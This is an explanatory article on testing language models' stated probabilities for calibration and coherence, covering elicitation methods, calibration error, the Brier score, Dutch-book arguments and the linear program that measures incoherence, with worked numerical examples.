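# Coherence and calibration as tests of a language model's stated probabilities

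## What do coherence and calibration each ask of a stated probability?

A stated probability is the number between 0 and 1 that a language model gives when asked how likely something is, such as that a treatment will work or that the model's own answer is right. Researchers judge these numbers by their calibration and coherence. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events occur, so about 70 percent of the events given 0.7 should happen. They are coherent if they are consistent with one another. For example, a model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 should give no rain 0.4.

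### Getting a number out of a model

To apply either standard, we first need to obtain a probability from the model. Elicitation is the procedure for doing this, including the wording, the context, and whether the model gets one question or many at once. Three kinds of elicitation are common.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". They wanted the confidence in words because the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer measures how likely that wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a claim can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim is almost certain.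 Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, dropped the special training and prompted chat models for a guess and the probability that it was correct.

A second approach measures the probability a model assigns to the word "true". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the experimenter can read off the probability of the "True" option without the model writing a number. Researchers usually divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False" so that the two add up to 1. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards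 Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 16 need some access to the model's internals and 11 use only the output text. Tian and colleagues avoided the need for token probabilities by asking the true-or-false question several times and counting the replies.

Sample agreement also relies on counting. The experimenter asks the same question many times with random sampling switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the share that agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew sixteen answers per question; if twelve name the same city, that city gets 0.75. Treating this share as the probability that the answer is right assumes that the variation among answers matches the model's uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, though most users of the method leave it unstated. The variation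 comes from the random choice of tokens, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches the model's uncertainty.

These methods do not give the same number. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran several on five small Qwen2.5 models and found almost no correlation (0.086) between the confidence the models stated in words and the signals from sampling and from the models' internal states. Even two ways of asking can give conflicting results. In 13,121 of 15,000 replies, the models stated a confidence of 90 percent or more. The researchers also posed the same questions as a game, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed in 26.8 percent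 of those high-confidence cases.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of context by keeping each answer fixed, changing only the text before it, and measuring the probability of the answer's tokens. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A finding that a model is calibrated or coherent therefore applies to the model together with the way its probabilities were elicited, and is of little use unless that elicitation is recorded.

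### Calibration and its error

Suppose a model gives probabilities for ten events, and someone later gives each event an outcome label, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. When the event is "this answer is correct", the label is the answer's grade.

| Stated probability | Outcome labels | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

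The model is calibrated at 0.8 and too high at 0.4, but five events are far too few to settle the matter. If each event in the lower row had a true chance of 0.4, independently of the rest, one or none of the five would occur about a third of the time. Judging calibration therefore takes a long list of events.

In long lists the stated probabilities take many values, so evaluators sort them into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and average the gaps. With $n_b$ of the $N$ events in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ for their average stated probability and $\bar y_b$ for the share that occurred,

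$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr| .$$

The technical name for this is expected calibration error, or ECE. For the table it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width and take the square root of the mean squared gap, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable to the second decimal.

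A worse problem than the bins is that uninformative forecasts can be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to all ten events in the table has a calibration error of zero, because five of them occur. That is better than the model's 0.10, even though the forecasts don't indicate which events to expect. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50 percent.

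The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which events that occur receive higher probabilities than events that do not. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that occurred has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. The model in the table scores 0.80, and the constant forecaster scores 0.50, which is chance level. AUROC does not measure calibration. Dividing every stated probability in the table by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.80, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities.

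### The Brier score

A single number that responds to both is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability $p_i$ and outcome label $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. The model in the table gets 0.18 and the constant forecaster 0.25, so the ranking by calibration error turns round.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its actual probability. To see why, let the forecaster's actual probability be $q$ and its report $p$. The expected score is

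$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$ and grows as the two move apart. Binned calibration error lacks this property, as Lin and colleagues note. A forecaster with excellent information about each case can score zero by withholding that information and reporting the overall frequency every time.

The same algebra splits the score into parts. Take bins so narrow that all the events in bin $b$ share one stated probability, $\bar p_b$, and let $\bar y_b$ again be the share of them that occurred. Averaging over the bins gives

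$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar y_b\,\bigl(1-\bar y_b\bigr).$$

The sum on the left is the calibration part. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) calls the other sum refinement. Refinement shrinks as the frequency in each group approaches 0 or 1, that is, as the forecaster separates events that nearly always happen from those that hardly ever do. For the table, the calibration part is 0.02 and the refinement part is 0.16.

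A finer version, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, separates the forecaster's sorting from the difficulty of the events. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) arrives at

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is again the calibration term, and lower is better. Resolution, which is subtracted from the score, measures how well the forecasts tell cases apart. It equals $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the overall frequency. Uncertainty, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, depends only on the events. The model in the table scores 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.18, and the constant forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes from this that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, since otherwise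 always stating the overall frequency would do at least as well.

Some real models behave much like the constant forecaster. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found that confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than sample agreement, with a calibration error of 0.033 against 0.068. But sample agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28 percent of these questions, and their confidence in words, after adjustment, stayed close to that rate and in most of the test conditions never rose above 0.5. These models are small and the ranking may well differ for larger ones, but a low calibration error can go with poor discrimination in a model of any size.

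Comparing calibration between models also requires caution when each model rates its own answers, because the models are rating different events. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that both assign a probability of 1.0 to every answer. If one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, their calibration errors are 0.2 and 0.4, although they express confidence in the same way.

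### Coherence and the two tickets

Coherence can be tested without knowing outcomes. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and treat the model's stated probability of rain as the price at which it will buy or sell that ticket. If the model gives 0.6 to rain and, in answer to a separate question, 0.6 to no rain, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the tickets will pay 1, so the model loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

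| Possible world | Bettor collects | Bettor pays on "rain" | Bettor pays on "no rain" | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| It does not rain | 1.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A possible world is one complete way in which all the events in question can turn out together. There are two here, and the bettor must pay out exactly 1 in each, so a profit of 0.20 is guaranteed. A set of bets that profits the bettor in every possible world is a Dutch book. If the model had given 0.4 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 0.80 and collected 1. The prices must add up to 1 to rule out a guaranteed profit from either trade.

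Stated probabilities are coherent when no Dutch book exists against them. Bruno de Finetti proved that this is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the possible worlds yielding all of them. Coherence doesn't require the probabilities to fit the facts, so a model that gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain is coherent even if the forecast is for a desert.

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this only in passing. De Finetti reached the idea independently and built on it. In his 1935 Paris lectures, published as *La prévision* (1937), he took the price a person puts on a ticket to be that person's probability, and called probabilities open to a Dutch book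 incoherent.

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, illustrates incoherence with a bookmaker who values a ticket on either of two horses at one ounce of gold, but puts a value of four ounces on a ticket that pays if either horse wins. Anyone can buy the two separate tickets from the bookmaker for two ounces in total, sell the bookmaker the combined ticket for four, and repeat. On Ramsey's view, as Skyrms presents it, the lost gold is a symptom of the bookmaker having put two prices on the same thing under two descriptions.

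Ramsey and de Finetti were writing about people, who have beliefs and money to lose. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat coherence as a property of a language model's responses, so they don't have to decide whether the model has beliefs in a comparable sense.

### Labels or logic

Calibration, unlike coherence, requires many outcome labels. For forecasts, that means waiting to see whether the events happen. For questions with known answers, it means grading the model's answers, which takes some judgment because "Washington" and "George Washington" are both right. Tian and colleagues used other language models as graders. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 of their automatic grades and found five wrong, all of them correct mathematical answers that the grader had marked down because of formatting. Each such mistake counts toward the calibration error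 as if the model had made it.

A coherence test needs no labels, but the tester must know how the events are logically related. Andrews and Sarkar divided a share's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked about each range and every combination of two or three ranges. The logical relations in this panel of 14 events are all known, so the answers can be checked for coherence before the market opens. Such relations are harder to find among ordinary questions. Matta and colleagues used a collection of two-step questions, where a correct answer to the whole implies a correct answer to the second step. A thousand unrelated trivia questions with one graded answer each would work well for measuring calibration but could not test coherence, because any probabilities between 0 and 1 are coherent when no event constrains another.

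## How is a set of stated probabilities tested for a Dutch book?

In the rain example, the bettor could find the winning bets by eye because two prices had to add up to 1 and did not. The probabilities for a panel of 14 events can be incoherent in many more ways, so a tester needs a procedure that finds a Dutch book whenever one exists. By de Finetti's theorem, the tester can do this by solving a single linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Its optimal value is the bettor's largest guaranteed profit, which equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones.

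### De Finetti's theorem

An event panel is the fixed set of logically linked events that the tester asks the model about. Let the events be $E_1,\dots,E_n$, the stated probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and the possible worlds $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $E_i$ occurs in world $\omega_j$ and 0 otherwise. A probability distribution gives each world a nonnegative weight $\pi_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of event $E_i$ is the total weight of the worlds in which it occurs, $\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$.

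The bettor's stake $b_i$ is the number of tickets on $E_i$ that the bettor buys at the price $p_i$. A negative stake means selling. In world $\omega_j$ the bettor's profit is

$$\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

By de Finetti's theorem, which Andrews (2026) states for a finite panel in *Revealed Rationality*, no choice of stakes makes this profit positive in every world if and only if some distribution $\pi$ yields all the stated probabilities, so that $p_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$ for every event.

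Suppose first that such a distribution exists. The average profit on event $E_i$ over the worlds, weighted by $\pi_j$, is $b_i(\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i)=0$. Every combination of bets therefore has an expected profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this half the converse Dutch Book theorem and credits it to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

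The other half is geometric. The $n$ stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point $p$ in $n$-dimensional space. Each world is also a point, with the zeros and ones of its column of $M$ as coordinates. The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of the world points, and they fill a flat-sided region with the worlds at its corners. If $p$ lies outside this region, a plane separates the two, so there are coefficients $b_i$ such that $\sum_i b_i q_i>\sum_i b_i p_i$ for every coherent $q$. The corners are coherent, so $\sum_i b_i M_{ij}>\sum_i b_i p_i$ for every world $\omega_j$. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the bettor's profit when the plane's coefficients $b_i$ are used as the stakes, and this profit is positive in every world.

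If x is the stated probability of rain and y that of no rain, the coherent answers lie on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model's answer of (0.6, 0.6) lies above it. The line x + y = 1.1 separates the two. Its coefficients are equal, so the bettor trades the two tickets in equal amounts. The model's prices lie above the line, so the bettor sells.

### Building the linear program

The theorem doesn't single out one set of winning stakes, and doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit. Measuring incoherence therefore requires a cap. Andrews and Sarkar let the sizes of the stakes, bought or sold, add up to at most 1, and look for the stakes that do best in the bettor's worst world:

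$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\,\le\,1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is the arbitrage profit. It is never negative, because the bettor can always stake nothing. By de Finetti's theorem, it is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent.

To set up the program, the tester first lists the worlds. In Andrews and Sarkar's share panel, these are four ranges of the next day's return: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and 1 or above, measured in standard deviations of the share's past 60 returns. Each of the 14 events has a row in the matrix, with a 1 under each range it includes and a 0 under the others. For example, the row for "between −1 and 1" is 0, 1, 1, 0.

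The tester uses the stated probabilities as the prices $p_i$. To put the worst-world minimum in the linear form a solver needs, the tester adds a variable $t$ for the guaranteed profit, requires the profit in each world to be at least $t$, and maximises $t$. To remove the absolute values, the tester splits each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold, neither of which may be negative. With 14 events and four worlds, the problem has 29 variables and five constraints, which is tiny for a modern solver.

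The test accounts for logic only through the columns of the matrix, which represent the possible worlds, so a mistake there can change the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true although its logical form does not make it so. If the tester includes a world where a ball is red and green all over, the test may miss a Dutch book, because bets that lose the model money in every world that can occur might not do so in that one. If the tester leaves out a world that can occur, the program may report a guaranteed profit on bets that could lose money.

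### A worked example and the nearest coherent set

Andrews and Sarkar print one particularly incoherent set of answers. Three of the 14 events produce the Dutch book:

| Event | Stated probability | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or above | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | buy ⅓ |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | buy ⅓ |
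| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | sell ⅓ |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167. They add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects ⅓ on one part and pays out ⅓ on the whole. If it falls anywhere else, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 in all four worlds.

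Under the cap on total stake, the arbitrage profit is the gap divided by the number of bets needed to exploit it. In the rain example, the gap was 0.20 and the bettor sold two whole tickets. With the cap, the bettor sells half of each ticket, so the profit is 0.10.

The figure 0.0111 is also the smallest change to each answer that would make the three answers coherent. Raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.0111 each and lowering 0.8167 by the same amount makes the two parts add up to the whole, at about 0.8056. If every change were smaller than 0.0111, the three together could not close the gap of 0.0334.

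For every panel, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee equals the smallest repair. The proof that the profit cannot exceed the repair is short. Let $q$ be any coherent set of probabilities and $d$ the largest difference between $q_i$ and $p_i$. Under the distribution behind $q$, the bettor's expected profit is $\sum_i b_i(q_i-p_i)$, which is at most $d$ when the stakes total 1. The profit in the worst world cannot exceed this expected profit, so no bettor can guarantee more than $d$.

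To show that some bettor can guarantee exactly the smallest such $d$, Andrews and Sarkar rewrite the arbitrage profit in three steps. Write $(M\pi)_i$ for the probability that the distribution $\pi$ gives to $E_i$, and let the stakes total at most 1 throughout:

$$\max_b \min_j \sum_i b_i(M_{ij}-p_i)=\max_b \min_\pi \sum_i b_i\bigl((M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr)$$

$$=\min_\pi \max_b \sum_i b_i\bigl((M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr)=\min_\pi \max_i \bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|.$$

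The first equality replaces the lowest profit in any single world with the lowest weighted average of profits across worlds, which is the same number because an average is never below the lowest profit in it. The second swaps the order of the two choices, which the minimax theorem allows because the expression is linear in the stakes and in the weights, and both range over closed, bounded convex sets. In the last step, the bettor knows $\pi$ and does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest discrepancy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the same argument and traces the equivalence to earlier work, including *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015).

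An arbitrage profit of 0.0111 therefore means that the model could become coherent by changing each answer by at most 1.11 percentage points, and that no smaller limit would be enough. The profit doesn't show which answer is wrong. The two parts might be right and the whole 3.34 points too high, or the error might lie in one of the parts. Nobody could earn this profit, because nobody can trade against the model's answers.

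Duality also gives a bound on the incoherence that rounding can cause. Andrews and Sarkar ask for probabilities to four decimal places. Rounding a coherent set of probabilities to four places moves each by at most 0.00005, so it can create an arbitrage profit no larger than that. The limit rises to 0.005 for answers in whole percentages and to 0.025 for answers in steps of five percentage points. A model that gives 0.33 to each of three equally likely outcomes has an arbitrage profit of 0.0033, which rounding alone can explain.

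A tester who asks the same questions several times must also choose whether to average the answers before solving the program or to solve it for each set of answers and average the profits. The first method never gives a higher profit than the second, because the coherent answers form a convex region. Andrews and Sarkar normally use the second, so their figure includes the incoherence of individual sets of answers.

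### Why a list of checks is not enough

Many tests of coherence check a few rules instead of solving the full program. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests agents built on language models, looks for Dutch books in three types of scenario, each comparing two probabilities. Two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability, an event should not receive a higher probability than a wider event that contains it, and the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1.

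Suppose that at most one of three candidates can win an election, and a model gives each of them a 0.5 probability of winning and a 0.5 probability of not winning. These answers pass every pairwise check. Each candidate's two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. Any two candidates' probabilities of winning also add up to 1, which is allowed for events that exclude each other. Finally, a win for one candidate implies that each of the others does not win, so the probability of the win must be no higher than the probability that another candidate does not win, and both are 0.5.

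A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.5 and pays out at most ⅓, for a guaranteed profit of at least ⅙. Vickers (2001), in *Logic, Probability, and Coherence*, uses a theorem of de Finetti's that the probabilities of a set of propositions add up to the expected number that are true. The probabilities stated here are incoherent because they add up to 1.5, but at most one candidate can win. The nearest coherent answers give each candidate ⅓, a change of almost 17 percentage points.

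The error grows with the number of candidates. If ten candidates each receive 0.5, every pair still adds up to 1. The bettor sells a tenth of a ticket on each, collects 0.5 and pays out at most 0.1. The pairwise checks don't detect this guaranteed profit of 0.4.

Solving the full program leaves no such gap. Andrews points out that, because the theorem holds in both directions, a set of answers that passes this test will also pass any other test of coherence.

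Another weakness of counting violations is that a tiny violation counts the same as a large one. *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling* (Finger, 2016) describes measures that count minimal conflicts, which are incoherent sets of statements that become coherent if any one statement is removed. A probability of 0.6 for both an event and its complement is one conflict, and so is a probability of 0.1 for a contradiction.

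De Bona and Finger proved that such counting cannot be made gradual without violating another requirement. No measure of incoherence can at once be zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, change only slightly when the probabilities do, and be unaffected by any statement that belongs to no minimal conflict.

The election shows why. Suppose the candidates' probabilities are $0.5+t$, $0.5+t$ and $0.5-t$, where $t$ is small and positive. The first two probabilities add up to more than 1, and they form the only minimal conflict because either of them plus the third adds up to exactly 1. Under the third requirement, the measure for all three candidates must therefore equal the measure for the first two alone. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the first two probabilities become coherent, so their measure must fall to zero. But all three probabilities approach 0.5, which is incoherent, so the measure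 for all three must stay above zero and the two measures cannot remain equal. De Bona and Finger keep the first two requirements and weaken the third. The arbitrage profit and a distance to the coherent region both satisfy the first two requirements.

### Other ways of capping the stakes

Capping the stakes differently makes the guaranteed profit equal a different distance. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) allows a stake of up to 1 on each bet. By a result of De Bona and Finger, the guaranteed profit then equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent set, which is the sum of the changes rather than the largest change. Only the last step of the derivation above differs, because a bettor who can place a full stake on every event exploits every discrepancy instead of just the largest. Capping the sum of the squared stakes gives the ordinary straight-line distance.

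*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) compares the sure profit from a Dutch book with the money at risk. If a ticket that pays 1 sells for 0.3, the buyer can lose 0.3 and the seller can lose 0.7. The paper treats these possible losses as sums that each side places in escrow. Dividing the sure profit by the bettor's total escrow gives the rate of profit, and dividing it by the total escrow of the bookmaker, here the language model, gives the rate of loss.

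The table below applies the four measures to three events, exactly one of which will occur. The two sets of prices and their rates of profit come from *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999). The prices in each set add up to 1.5.

| Total that may not exceed 1 | Distance to the nearest coherent set | Prices 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Prices 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
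|---|---|---|---|
| All stakes together | Largest change | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Each stake separately | Sum of the changes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bettor's escrow | Largest relative change: cuts as a share of $1-p$, rises as a share of $p$ | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Bookmaker's escrow | Largest relative change: cuts as a share of $p$, rises as a share of $1-p$ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only the rate of profit distinguishes the two sets of prices. At 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the bettor gets the highest rate by selling only the first two tickets. This brings in 1.3 against a payout of at most 1, which guarantees a profit of at least 0.3 with 0.7 at risk. Selling the third ticket as well would add 0.2 to the guaranteed profit but 0.8 to the amount at risk.

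De Bona and Staffel prefer stakes to escrows because, for statements that are certainly true, escrows give small and large errors the same rate of loss. If a model gives such a statement 0.99, the bettor buys the ticket and gains 0.01, which is all the model had at risk, so the rate of loss is 1. The rate is also 1 if the model gives the statement 0.01. With a cap on the stake, the guaranteed profit is 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

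They also prefer a cap on each bet to a cap on the total, because a cap on the total makes the bettor exploit only the worst incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain in each of two unrelated cities. With a cap on the total stake, the arbitrage profit is 0.10 for one city and still 0.10 for both. With a cap on each bet, it rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Andrews and Sarkar's measure behaves like a cap on the total. When they pooled the separate one-day panels of two shares, the profit was the larger of the two panels' profits.

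The cap on the total has a practical advantage for judging a language model, because the result stays in percentage points of a single answer however long the panel is. The sum of changes can grow just because the tester asks more questions. But neither figure can fall when the tester adds events, so models should be compared on the same panel.

The guaranteed profit is safest to read as a measure of how far the probabilities are from coherence, not of the practical harm of being incoherent. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that how much a bettor can exploit someone's probabilities is a poor measure of how well those probabilities guide action, and that proper scoring rules measure this better.

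### Worlds multiply

Andrews notes that a computer can solve the linear program in time polynomial in the number of events and worlds. The difficulty is that the number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of shares and days. A share with four possible ranges has four worlds on one day, 16 over two days and 256 over four. Andrews and Sarkar's panel for two shares on one day has 44 events but only 16 worlds, so the program is small. Ten shares on one day would give 1,048,576 worlds, and 20 shares about a trillion. Similarly, $n$ yes-or-no questions with no logical links among them give $2^n$ worlds, and a tester who asks about combinations of those questions needs a column for each world.

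The general problem of deciding whether any distribution fits a given list of probabilities for logical formulas is called probabilistic satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. If $n$ stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most $n+1$ worlds yields them. A computer can check such a distribution quickly, but finding one is hard. If a model gives probability 1 to every clause of a logical puzzle, its answers are coherent exactly when some world makes all the clauses true. A polynomial-time test of coherence would therefore also solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

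NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many panels are much easier to test. Finger lists four algorithms for the problem and reports a phase transition for all of them, which in problems of this kind means a sharp change from instances that almost always have a solution to instances that almost never do. The hardest instances tend to lie near that change. A tester who designs the panel can also keep the number of worlds small, as Andrews and Sarkar do.

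When a panel is too large to test in full, the tester can limit how many events a bettor may combine in one book. Dragonevskiy defines levels of such bettors. At level 2, a book may combine an event with its negation, or two wordings of the same question. At level 3, it may also use rules that link three statements, such as the rule that a conjunction is true exactly when both of its parts are. Higher levels allow longer chains of inference.

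Dragonevskiy's Theorem 5 shows that the best guaranteed profit at level $k$ equals the largest distance from coherence in any permitted set of at most $k$ events, with each set considered separately. Raising $k$ never lowers this profit, and when $k$ equals the number of events, the bettor can guarantee as much as in the full program. For a fixed $k$, the computation takes polynomial time. A panel of 100 events has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of true and false.

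This reduces the computation only if the tester knows which of those combinations are possible. For two long logical formulas, working this out can be as hard as the full problem. Dragonevskiy avoids this difficulty by admitting only sets that match an inference rule chosen in advance, so the tester knows the possible combinations from the start. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the mathematics of such local tests is standard. The new step is to match each level to a bettor of limited means and use the levels to define degrees of understanding in a language model.

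A low profit at one level does little to rule out a high profit at the next. Suppose 20 events are mutually exclusive and a model gives each a probability of ⅓. The probabilities of any three add up to 1, so a bettor limited to three events per book has no guaranteed profit. A bettor who can sell a twentieth of a ticket on each of the 20 events collects ⅓ and pays out at most 0.05, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.28.

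## Can the criterion be applied to a language model, and is the test objective?

The profit in the linear program is hypothetical, so it takes a further argument to conclude that probabilities open to a Dutch book are defective. Philosophers developed that argument for people. Applied to a language model, it runs as follows:

1. The probability that the model states for an event is its degree of belief in the event.
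2. Anyone with a degree of belief of 0.6 in an event should accept 0.6 as the price of a ticket on it, whether buying or selling.
3. If the degrees of belief are incoherent, some combination of acceptable tickets loses money in every possible world.
4. It is irrational to have degrees of belief that make such a combination acceptable.

The claim about losing combinations is de Finetti's theorem, which holds for any list of numbers, whether it comes from a person, a model or a roll of dice. The other three claims are harder to defend.

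### Betting and losing

Even a person may decline a bet at odds that match their degree of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both. A language model has no money, so it is unclear what accepting a price would mean. Researchers can give a model points to win or lose, but its choices may not match its stated probabilities. In the game that Ghosh and colleagues set up, models often passed on questions where their stated confidence made answering the better choice. Andrews cites similar work by Yamin and colleagues, in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

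The argument from a possible loss to irrationality is also weak. In the rain example, the model loses 0.20 if the bettor sells it both tickets, but gains 0.20 if the bettor buys both from it. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the second case a "Czech book". If the chance of a sure loss were a reason to be coherent, the chance of a sure gain would seem to be a reason to be incoherent.

Skyrms reads Ramsey as saying that a Dutch book is only a symptom of pricing one thing in two ways, as the bookmaker did with the two horses. On this reading neither objection matters, because the inconsistent pricing is a fault even if nobody bets. For people, this argument requires the values of payoffs to add up, and often they don't. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than the sum of their separate prices. Skyrms deals with this by measuring payoffs in utility. A tester of language models doesn't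 need a theory of utility, because the tickets exist only in the calculation and their payoffs are plain numbers.

Some incoherence doesn't fit this reading. A person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might give it a probability of 0.9. This is incoherent because the theorem is true in every possible world, but the person has not obviously put two values on the same thing. The philosopher Brian Hedden has also pointed out that the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Someone who regards 0.6 as a fair price for both buying and selling a ticket on rain has already accepted 0.4 as the fair price of a ticket on no rain.

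Andrews and Sarkar avoid most of these difficulties by judging only the model's responses. Incoherent responses are still a practical problem for anyone who relies on them. Suppose the organiser of a garden party will move it indoors if rain is more likely than not, and the model gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain. The party moves indoors if the organiser asks about rain and stays outside if the organiser asks about dry weather. Ramsey complained that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. Here the user's choice depends on the form of the question, so the complaint applies whether or not the model believes anything.

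### Do the numbers express beliefs?

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally. These scientists often want to train honest models, and honesty requires that what a model reports match some internal state. But a model could be calibrated or coherent just by imitating a person who is.

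Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. A small network trained on a model's internal activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations carry information about truth. That doesn't show that the model represents the information as a belief, let alone one with a numerical strength.

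They also doubt that the usual methods would measure degrees of belief if models had them. When a model states its confidence in words, random sampling picks one of several numbers it might have given. Repeating the question gives a distribution of answers, but its shape depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens.

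Changing the temperature alone can make coherent answers incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a tester asks about each, counting how often the model answers "yes". At a temperature of 1, the shares of "yes" are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of "yes" against "no". Even odds stay even, but odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 9, so the shares become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, for an arbitrage profit of 0.10, although the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution of tokens. Even then, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief.

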